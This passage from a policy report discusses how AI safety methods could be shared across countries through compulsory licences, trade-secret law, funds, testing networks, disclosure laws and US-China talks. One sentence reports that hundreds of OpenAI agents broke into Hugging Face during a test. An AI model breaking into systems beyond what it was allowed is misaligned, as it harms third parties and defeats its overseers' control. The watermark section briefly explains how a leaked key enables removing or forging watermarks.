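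When a patent does block a method, governments can issue a compulsory licence under Article 31 of TRIPS, which is not limited to medicines. Flythström and Jha report that most of the national groups in AIPPI's survey accepted cybersecurity as a reason for such a licence. AIPPI (2025) then adopted a resolution that treats all technical fields alike but reserves compulsory licences for exceptional situations such as emergencies (reprinted in AIPPI Eesti's *AIPPI soovitused intellektuaalomandi õiguskaitse valdkonnas*, 2025).

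Lawyers disagree about whether a government may also license trade secrets. *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) argues that it may. Article 39 of TRIPS protects secrets against dishonest commercial practices, and the paper argues that using a secret with a government's authorisation is not dishonest. It adds that TRIPS expressly forbids compulsory licences for trade marks but contains no such ban for secrets. *Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets* (Solovy and Raju, 2022) argues that such licences are illegal under both international and domestic law. No WTO panel has settled the question.

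Permission to copy something is more useful when copying is easy, and software is much easier to copy than medicine. A classifier with 12 billion weights takes up about 24 gigabytes, which an ordinary office connection can download in about half an hour. Canada's HIV tablets took more than four years to reach Rwanda. A country also doesn't need a factory to run a classifier, since its developers can rent computers. But a patent licence does not include the owner's weights or training data, so easy copying helps only developers who already have something to copy.

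A company may not want the method at all. Someone with HIV benefits directly from treatment, whereas weapons screening mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it. A compulsory licence allows a company to use an invention but doesn't oblige it to. If the company isn't interested, a law requiring safeguards would do more than a licence.

Compulsory licensing might harm research less in AI safety than in medicine, because the owner of a safety method also gains when others use it. Anthropic's staff are a little safer if a chatbot in Jakarta refuses to help with a weapon. An AI company therefore has some reason to develop and share safety methods even without royalties, which makes compelling it to share them less necessary.

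AI companies could, however, respond to frequent compulsory licensing by keeping more of their work secret. A competitor can often analyse a pill and work out how to make it, so a drug company that gave up its patents would have little protection. But an AI company can keep its method on its own servers. If it stopped publishing, foreign developers would lose the papers that have helped them most.

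Security is a harder problem than compensating the owner. An HIV drug poses little danger in the wrong hands, but a classifier's training data may contain information about weapons, and a government could retrain the classifier for censorship. A royalty makes up for the owner's lost sales but does not protect the people a leak would put at risk.

### A patented watermark detector

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer adds to AI-generated text or images so that software can recognise them later. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a chatbot uses a secret key and the previous word to divide its vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured words. It then picks favoured words slightly more often. A detector with the same key repeats the division and counts the favoured words. If half the vocabulary is favoured each time, the score is:

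score = (favoured words − half of all words) ÷ (half the square root of all words)

In a 200-word text, chance alone would produce about 100 favoured words. If there are 130, the score is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Text without the watermark would score that high less than once in 10,000 tries.

Suppose an American company has a Brazilian patent on a detector for its chatbot's watermark and refuses to license it. A developer in São Paulo wants to supply the detector to newsrooms before an election. Brazil's government could declare a public interest and license the patent on the usual terms of TRIPS Article 31, as it did with the HIV drug efavirenz.

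The developer would receive the right to make and sell the detector in Brazil and could use the patent as a guide. But it could not tell which words the American chatbot had favoured without the secret key, which Article 31 would not require the owner to supply.

Forcing the company to disclose the key could also make the watermark unreliable. Anyone who obtained the key could rewrite AI text to remove the watermark, or add it to a politician's genuine words to make them look fake. The company could more safely keep the key and check texts that journalists send in. In 2025, Google began offering such a service, SynthID Detector, to some journalists and researchers.

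The licence would be more useful to a Brazilian company that wanted to watermark its own chatbot's text, because the company could choose its own key. But the licence would be valid only in Brazil. If the American company had an Argentine patent too, Argentina would have to issue its own licence, and the exception that lets countries make medicines mainly for export does not cover software. Flythström and Jha found that the national groups disagreed on whether cross-border licences should exist.

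The German government would probably have to use national law to impose a compulsory licence. Three emergency laws can trigger the European Union's crisis licence. Two cover public health and one covers severe disruption to the internal market, so a wave of fake election news would not obviously qualify. Even if it did, the licence would end with the emergency.

### The unpublished weapons classifier

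Suppose a chatbot company in Manchester wants Anthropic's weapons classifier, including the private weights, training data and threshold settings. Under the Patents Act 1977, the British government can license any British patents on the classifier or authorise their use for its own purposes (Crown use), but Gurgula and McDonagh find no equivalent power over trade secrets.

The government already has some of the know-how because the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards, but Anthropic supplied it voluntarily. Passing it to a competitor could breach a duty of confidence and would give every developer a reason to stop cooperating with the institute. A request under Britain's freedom of information law would probably fail, since the law exempts information that a public body received in confidence.

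Gurgula and McDonagh want Parliament to create a compulsory licence for trade secrets, modelled on the contracts companies use to share technology voluntarily. It would define what the owner must transfer, require the recipient to keep it confidential, restrict later use and set a fair payment. For a medicine, the transfer would include manufacturing information and a sample for comparison. The equivalent for the classifier would be the training data, the settings and a working copy.

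A British law requiring companies to license their trade secrets would be hard to enforce against a company in San Francisco. A patent is a state's promise that its courts will stop other people from using an invention, so the state can license it without the owner's help by withdrawing that promise for a particular user. With a trade secret, somebody has to hand over the information. British officials cannot seize it in California without American consent, and an American court might well refuse to enforce their order.

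Britain has power over a company's staff, property and sales in Britain. It could order Anthropic's British subsidiary to comply, fine it or stop it from doing business there. But the subsidiary might not have the training data, and the parent company might withdraw from Britain rather than disclose it. Kenya could pass the same law but would have less influence, since a company would lose far less by leaving Kenya.

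The US government could compel Anthropic directly. Gurgula and McDonagh regard the Defense Production Act as a power of compulsion that Britain lacks. But American officials have little reason to use a defence law to supply a foreign competitor, and they control some of the parts it would need. A British order could not release the NNSA's nuclear indicators or replace an American export licence for weapons data.

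If the transfer did go ahead, the Manchester company would get a working classifier much sooner than it could build one. It would still lack its builders' judgement, which it would need when users found new ways round the classifier. A court would find it much harder to make reluctant engineers teach that judgement well than to order a company to deliver files.

### A foreign institute's request to test a model

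A compulsory licence would not help Britain's AI Security Institute test an American model before release. The institute wants the company to run a particular model on the company's own computers and let British staff query it, preferably with the safeguards off. Even a licence to every patent in the model would only let the institute copy the inventions, and would not require the company to provide this access.

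A government would need a law on access instead. The EU has one in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if other information is insufficient or the Commission suspects serious risks across the EU. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

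Britain could pass a similar law and make access a condition of selling AI models there. The institute would then have the right to query a model as deeply as the law allowed. It would still need enough skilled testers and a secure place to work. The company would also have to be free to cooperate, and an American order like the one of June 2026 would prevent that.

Governments have less leverage over unreleased models than over those already on the market. A government can threaten to stop sales, but that threat has little force if the company does not plan to sell the model in that country. The EU's powers have a similar weakness, because the AI Act mainly governs models that companies have put on the EU market.

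### What the EU made Microsoft disclose

The EU once forced an American software company to share secrets with competitors. In September 1998 Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft for documentation so that Sun's software could work properly with Windows networks. According to Samba's *Freeing up the Windows workgroup protocols*, Microsoft refused and Sun complained to the European Commission that December. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, fined it €497 million and ordered it to disclose the specifications of its protocols, the rules computers on a network use to exchange information.

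The Court of First Instance (2007), an EU court, upheld that part of the decision. It held that a dominant company's refusal to license intellectual property can be illegal if three conditions hold and the company has no objective justification:

- Competitors need the product or service to do business in a neighbouring market.
- The refusal shuts out effective competition there.
- The refusal prevents a new product that customers would want.

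A request for the weapons classifier would probably fail this test. Companies already sell chatbots without it, so it isn't indispensable, and Anthropic could argue that keeping it secret protects the public. The test also requires harm to competition, so a refusal that made the world more dangerous but left the market competitive would not meet it.

The order gave competitors less than Microsoft's full technology. Page and Childers (2008), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the European Microsoft Decision*, describe the licence that followed in December 2007, more than nine years after Sun's request. It went to a non-profit organisation acting for free software developers, including the Samba project, whose programs let other operating systems work with Windows networks. The organisation paid €10,000 for documentation that its developers had to keep confidential. They received no patent rights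 and had to write their own programs.

Samba was unusually well prepared to use the documents, because its developers had spent more than a decade working out Microsoft's protocols by watching network traffic. Talking directly with Microsoft's engineers also helped, and Samba's lawyer was surprised by how forthcoming Microsoft's staff were. A separate American programme greatly improved Microsoft's documentation but, according to Page and Childers, brought little apparent benefit to competitors. In Europe, fines kept pressure on Microsoft, and in 2012 a court upheld a further penalty of €860 million because the company had not offered access on reasonable terms, according to Agence Europe's *2008 Microsoft penalty payment upheld but reduced* (2012).

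The watermark detector is a closer match for this case than the classifier is, because a detector has to recognise a pattern that another company's chatbot produces, much as Samba had to interpret messages from Windows. But a watermark may stop working once its key is released, whereas a protocol still works after everyone has learned it.

Microsoft had objected that some servers could cooperate only if they used the same internal logic, and that disclosure would therefore expose its algorithms. The court replied that a general description of the relevant algorithm would be enough. Anthropic has already published a general description of its classifier, so a similar order might reveal very little more.

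The court also struck down part of the Commission's plan for checking compliance. The Commission had wanted an outside trustee with independent access to Microsoft's staff, premises and source code, but no EU law allowed the Commission to grant such powers. A regulator that wants outside experts to examine AI models therefore needs clear authority from lawmakers, which the AI Act provides in the EU.

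A newer EU law, the Data Act, comes closer to a compulsory licence for trade secrets. If the owner of a connected product, such as a car or a factory machine, asks for its data to be shared with a repair company, the business holding the data must usually share them, even if they include trade secrets. The repair company must keep those secrets confidential. Lawmakers can therefore require a business to disclose a secret to a chosen recipient without making it public. But the duty covers data generated by using a product, not the knowledge needed to build it.

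### The campaign for a climate declaration

From about 2007, some developing countries and activists tried to extend the medicines model to climate change by seeking a climate version of the Doha Declaration on medicines. In 2007 the European Parliament called for a study of whether to amend TRIPS to allow compulsory licences for environmentally necessary technologies. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Bolivia and other developing countries proposed measures that included issuing compulsory licences for climate technologies and excluding them from patents.

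Rich countries resisted. In 2009 the US House of Representatives voted unanimously to oppose any weakening of intellectual property rights in a climate treaty. The agreements reached in Copenhagen that year and in Cancún the next did not mention intellectual property. Ecuador raised the matter at the WTO in 2013, but members did not agree on a declaration, and the 2015 Paris Agreement does not mention intellectual property either.

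Political opposition was only part of the reason, since drug companies and the American government had fought the medicines campaign too. Supporters of a climate declaration also had weaker evidence that patents were blocking anyone. The lawyer John Barton concluded in 2007 that patents were unlikely to be a serious barrier to solar power, wind power or biofuels in developing countries. Much of the basic technology was no longer under patent, and many companies offered competing technologies, whereas a patient who needs a particular HIV drug often has no alternative. Arnaud de la Tour and colleagues found in 2011 that Chinese solar companies had acquired their technology mainly by buying manufacturing equipment and hiring skilled people, many of whom had studied or worked abroad.

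AI safety looks more like solar power than HIV treatment in this respect. A developer who cannot use one company's classifier can choose another or train its own, and hiring an experienced engineer may help more than a patent licence. A campaign for an AI safety declaration would also have no equivalent of South Africa's patients, who could point to an existing drug that they could not afford.

Refrigeration provides better support for compulsory licences. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, required countries to phase out certain refrigerants. A few companies outside India controlled the technology for HFC-134a, a leading substitute. The trade expert Jayashree Watal reported that Indian manufacturers seeking this technology faced a price of $25 million or demands such as majority ownership of a joint venture. One Indian company, SRF, eventually developed its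 own process. A patent licence alone would not have given the manufacturers the know-how, but they did need the technology because the treaty was phasing out their old product.

European AI standards could put developers in the same position if they required a patented method. Before adopting such a method, the standards bodies could ask the patent owner to promise reasonable licences, which could prevent most disputes. A compulsory licence would then be useful mainly against an owner who had stayed out of the process and later refused to license the patent.

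## Arrangements for sharing safety methods between countries

Compulsory licences are for owners who refuse to share, while most other arrangements depend on owners who are willing to share or can be paid or persuaded to. An arrangement is useful only if it helps a developer abroad meet at least one of the four conditions for diffusion: legal right, permission to export, knowledge, and a reason and the means to adopt the method.

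### Open publication with an export exemption

Under the simplest arrangement, laboratories publish safety research unless they have a specific reason not to, and governments promise in advance not to apply export controls to it. Existing rules already exempt published work, so this promise would matter for unpublished material, such as private code, notes on threshold settings or conversations with foreign engineers.

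No government is known to have adopted such an exemption for AI safety, but American export rules contain two possible models. The first covers work on technical standards. After the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, some American companies limited their participation in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because explaining a technology there might have required a licence. The Commerce Department exempted much of this work in 2020 and widened the exemption in 2022 and 2024. An American engineer could probably rely on it to discuss a safety test with Z.ai's staff while drafting a public standard, but not to help Z.ai run the test.

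The other model for sharing safety methods is the American rule that put the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools into effect in 2022. It includes the 2017 exemptions for reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. Companies can send most other controlled items to most countries without a licence, but they need one to send them to many government bodies in countries that worry American officials.

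An AI exemption could likewise name specific activities:

- reporting a jailbreak or an accident
- sharing test software and results
- explaining how to train and run a safeguard

It could exclude anything that contains controlled information about weapons, so the NNSA's nuclear indicators would stay where they are.

Human-feedback training spread quickly to China and France after OpenAI's 2022 paper, which is good evidence for open publication. The evidence for adding an exemption is weaker. Most safety methods don't need an export licence now, so the exemption would mainly reassure lawyers. That could still be worth doing, because HP gave up a hacking contest simply because it found the export rules too complicated. But an exemption would not prevent another order like the one in June 2026 unless it also limited the department's power to issue such orders.

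Exempting "safety research" as a whole would require someone to decide what counts. A company could describe almost any work on training as safety work, and training with human feedback would have qualified even though it also contributed a lot to capabilities. Exempting specific activities instead would reduce this problem, though officials would still have to judge borderline cases.

### A licensing body like the Medicines Patent Pool

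The Medicines Patent Pool negotiates with drug companies on behalf of generic manufacturers. Unitaid, an international health agency, set it up in Geneva in 2010. The pool chooses important medicines, asks each patent owner for a licence covering a list of countries, and then sublicenses any qualified manufacturer that wants to supply them. It checks that the manufacturers meet quality standards and publishes the licences on its website. Patent owners take part voluntarily, and the American company Gilead was the first drug company to sign, in 2011.

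The pool's most important licence covers dolutegravir, an HIV drug owned by ViiV Healthcare, which agreed to the licence in 2014. The adult licence now covers more than 90 countries, and manufacturers pay no royalties on sales in the poorest of them. In 2017 donors and generic companies announced a price of about $75 a year for a combination pill containing the drug.

Sandeep Juneja and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the Medicines Patent Pool's HIV licences would save $2.3 billion by 2028, or $43 for every dollar spent on running the pool. In 2022 Sébastien Morin and colleagues estimated that the dolutegravir licence alone would save about $3.1 billion and prevent about 150,000 deaths by 2032. Some of the researchers in both studies worked for the pool. Both studies compare the real world with a hypothetical one without the pool's licences, but companies might have granted some licences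 anyway, as Gilead had done before the pool existed.

The economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a large and immediate increase in licensing when a drug entered the pool, but a much smaller effect on sales. Because the pool licenses many countries as a bundle, a manufacturer could hold the right to sell in a country and never sell there. Diffusion requires use, so counting licences overstates the pool's success.

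AI has nothing quite like the pool. The Shared AI License Foundation licenses patents only among its paying members. ROOST, a non-profit launched in Paris in February 2025, is more similar because it helps distribute free safety tools, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, but it does not negotiate for rights that owners want to keep. A pool for AI safety would need to cover copyright and trained weights as well as patents. It could, for instance, ask Meta for permission to sublicense Llama Guard 4 to companies in Munich.

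Few developers are known to have the problem that a pool of this kind would solve. Its licences would also be hard to limit to poorer countries, as drug companies limit theirs. Pfizer's licence for its Covid-19 pill covered 95 countries with a little over half the world's population and left out Brazil. A company can keep cheap pills out of Germany by marking the packets and watching the ports, but stopping a start-up in Nairobi from selling a cheaply licensed classifier to German customers over the internet would be much harder. The licence would need to restrict where customers are, and somebody would have to enforce that.

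### Paying for adoption, as the Multilateral Fund did

Developing countries that wanted to replace ozone-destroying chemicals needed money as well as technology. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund to provide the money. China and India joined the treaty only after that agreement.

Rich countries pay into the fund. A committee of seven members from rich countries and seven from developing ones approves projects, and four agencies, including the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, carry them out. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra amount a factory spends to switch to safer chemicals. It does not pay for a new factory that the owner would have built anyway.

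The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. The money has bought new equipment for makers of refrigerators and insulating foam, training for repair technicians, and patent licences and royalties. It also pays for small government offices in more than 140 countries, whose staff track imports and enforce the rules. One of the largest grants, $150 million approved in 1999, paid China to close its factories that made CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals.

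Countries have phased out about 98% of the ozone-destroying substances they used in 1990, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The fund was only partly responsible, because the treaty also set deadlines and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A refrigerator company therefore needed the new chemicals to remain in business, and the fund made the change affordable.

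Payment did not guarantee compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. A second team later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted. Air sampling cannot show whether a company in another country has switched off its classifier, although testers could send the company's chatbot forbidden requests.

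#### What a fund for AI safety would buy

The rule on incremental costs is easy to apply to AI safety methods. Suppose the start-up in Jakarta spends $400,000 a year on computing. Anthropic's first weapons classifier would have added 23.7%, or about $95,000, which a fund could pay. The newer version would add only about $4,000, but the start-up would need access to its chatbot's internal activity.

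Training a classifier need not be expensive either. By the formula used for export thresholds, adjusting an existing model with 12 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 7 × 10^19 operations. A single advanced chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would finish in about 50 hours, which would cost $125 at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would cost 10,000 times as much, or $1.25 million. Free models are available to start from, so a fund should rarely pay to train one from scratch.

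Most of the money would do more good elsewhere:

- Staff exchanges would let engineers who have run a safeguard spend several months with a team that is building one. At an assumed $100,000 each, 50 exchanges a year would cost $5 million.
- Computing time would let small companies and universities attack their own safeguards repeatedly, and would pay for screening once the safeguard was in use.
- Tested components would include classifiers and test questions in languages that the big developers neglect, such as Indonesian, with published error rates.

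The history of vaccine production supports funding exchanges of people first, since both the Serum Institute and Afrigen relied on experienced advisers. These exchanges would still have to follow deemed-export rules when a foreign engineer trains in the United States, so a fund would work better alongside an export exemption.

Small programmes already exist. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund of £15 million that also offers computing time donated by Amazon. The project pays for new research, not for companies to adopt methods that already work. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills and computing capacity in developing countries, but safety is only part of that plan.

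Every country would prefer that others pay for these arrangements. Blomquist and colleagues describe one possible solution, which is for the public good to be provided by what economists call a privileged group, meaning one or a few states that gain so much from it that they will provide it whatever others do. For example, the United States might find it worth paying for the safeguards on a poorly protected foreign chatbot if that chatbot could help a terrorist attack New York. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately can make a technological race worse.

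The comparison is weakest on demand, because no treaty requires chatbot companies to screen for weapons-related content. Without such a rule, some companies might install a classifier when paid to and remove it when the payments stopped.

### The network of government testing institutes

Governments have made more progress in sharing ways to test models. In November 2024 they founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work more accurately, since the members mostly compare measurement methods.

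The ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia are not members.

The network has run three joint tests:

| Results published | What the members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, false statements and use of several languages | Differences in method need careful records before anyone can compare results |
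| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in ten languages | Safeguards do not hold up equally well in every language, and automated graders are not equally reliable |
| July 2025 | Whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Testing agents raises new problems of method, which were the main subject of the exercise |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said that in the first exercise, its members tested the same model with two free tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. If the tools gave different scores, a foreign developer would not know which to trust. Running both helped the members make the tools work together.

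The second exercise is most directly useful to developers outside the richest countries. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an attempt to find a common way to test models in different languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay, which is close to Indonesian. A start-up in Jakarta that bought an American chatbot could not assume that safeguards tested in English would work for its customers.

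AISI lists nine participants in the third exercise, including Kenya but not the United States. The members divided the work, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. Taking part therefore gave European officials practice in running the tests, which they could not have got from reading a report.

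The network has started to turn the results into general advice. After members met in Seoul in 2026, it issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its first document on best practice. The document begins with how to define the purpose of testing and choose a test. Anyone can read it, so it could help a company in São Paulo as well as the institutes.

The network has no power over AI companies. In its first two exercises, members avoided this problem by testing models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. They can't download the weights of the most advanced closed models. Even the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests under voluntary agreements. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, and already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety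 Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. Britain's temporary loss of access to new American models showed that network membership does not protect an institute from a decision in Washington.

Several universities and research organisations launched China's counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. China has also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China's absence from the network protects sensitive tests from a rival, but it also means that the members develop common methods without the country that makes the most widely used open-weight models. A reasonable compromise would be to share only the least sensitive work with Chinese testers, such as the multilingual exercise, which already included Mandarin.

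### Laws that require companies to publish safety documents

The network helps testers learn from one another. Disclosure laws require developers to explain their practices publicly, so people in other countries can read what a company publishes to comply with California law as easily as Californians can.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
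| What the public can read | A safety framework, and a report on each new advanced model | A safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The strictest American duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The EU presumes that its extra safety duties apply to models trained using more than 10^25 operations. The table's European entries on published summaries and reporting deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

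California requires a company's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the risk and whether it uses outside testers. The report on a new model summarises the results of these assessments. A developer in Nairobi can learn from these documents which dangers to test for, which results should cause alarm and what kinds of safeguards others use in response.

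Another country will not learn how to build a safeguard from what companies publish under California or European law. California lets companies remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, provided they describe what they removed and why. Incident reports go to officials, and the public gets at most an anonymous summary. In Europe, companies send the full framework and model report to the AI Office in Brussels, whose staff must keep confidential information secret, so the most useful know-how goes no further than those regulators.

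All five US-owned companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published frameworks by June 2026, but most had done so before California's law took effect, so the law can hardly have caused those first versions. The law is useful because it stops a company from quietly withdrawing its framework when a competitor cuts corners. DeepSeek's policy is better evidence that published frameworks spread, because it probably drew indirectly on American frameworks and no American law required it.

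Giving the documents legal force may also make them less informative. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework or making a seriously misleading statement about risk, so a careful lawyer would advise the company to promise less. Readers abroad might then get a document from every large company but learn less from each than they did from the best voluntary ones.

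### Exchange between the United States and China

Neither an American disclosure law nor the institutes' network gives Chinese and American officials a way to talk to each other. Their first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the two teams mismatched because the American team consisted of technical experts and the Chinese team of political and foreign-policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached when the paper was written, and notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

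Official contact resumed in 2026, and in May Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue. According to the Center for AI Safety, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the United States could hold such talks only because it was ahead. If he is right, the talks may not last, since the lead is shrinking.

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than two weeks earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

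Days later, the U.S. and Chinese governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promised another exchange by the end of November. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during what was meant to be a test. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack, and a quick warning could have corrected that mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only accept that they share some weaknesses to set up such a system, and don't have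 to trust each other first.

The new U.S.-China channel for reporting AI incidents may not work when it is needed. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. Private companies, whose engineers would probably notice an accident first, have no announced role.

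Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. Disputes over chips and export controls remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reported an agreement on minimum guardrails in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but this is weak evidence without a published text. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place.

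None of these talks has visibly moved a safety method across the border. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue agreed goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The official exchange has so far been coordination. The other side can learn what to look for from a warning about an accident, but the warning doesn't supply a remedy.

Unofficial exchanges have lasted longer than official ones. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, have worked together on AI and security since October 2019, according to the centre's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who took part for seven years, discusses shared worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological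 weapons. Scientists from China and Western countries have also issued joint statements through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings can continue when governments aren't speaking, but the participants can't grant an export licence or order a company to share anything.

Companies and universities have probably moved more technical knowledge between countries than either kind of dialogue. Bucknall and colleagues cite Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it much easier to train networks with many layers. Developers around the world adopted it. A similar laboratory for AI safety would let engineers from both countries share know-how daily, but current export controls and suspicions of theft would make one very hard to open.

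In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that China and the United States should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. The two governments could begin with work that reveals little, such as joint tests of chatbots for false statements. Xiao also recommends putting career officials on both teams, because the American nuclear laboratories took years to rebuild contact with China after politics ended their exchanges in 1999.

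### The arrangements compared

The entries describe what each arrangement would do for a commercial developer in a country such as Brazil or Indonesia, except in the last row, which concerns developers in the United States and China.

| Arrangement | Legal right to use the method | Permission to send it abroad | Enough knowledge | Reason and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication with an export exemption | Mostly, unless someone has already applied for a patent | Yes, except for weapons information | Partly | No |
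| Licensing body | Yes, if owners agree | No | Only if the licence includes know-how | Lower cost, but no new reason |
| International fund | Yes, if it pays for licences | No | Yes, through staff exchanges | Means, but a lasting reason only if a rule requires adoption |
| Network of testing institutes | For its published methods | No | Partly, and only about testing | No |
| Disclosure laws | No new right | Not needed for published documents | A little | Some pressure on developers that the laws cover |
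| US–China dialogue | No | Not so far | Warnings about accidents, if the channel works | Possibly, if warnings make the danger clearer |
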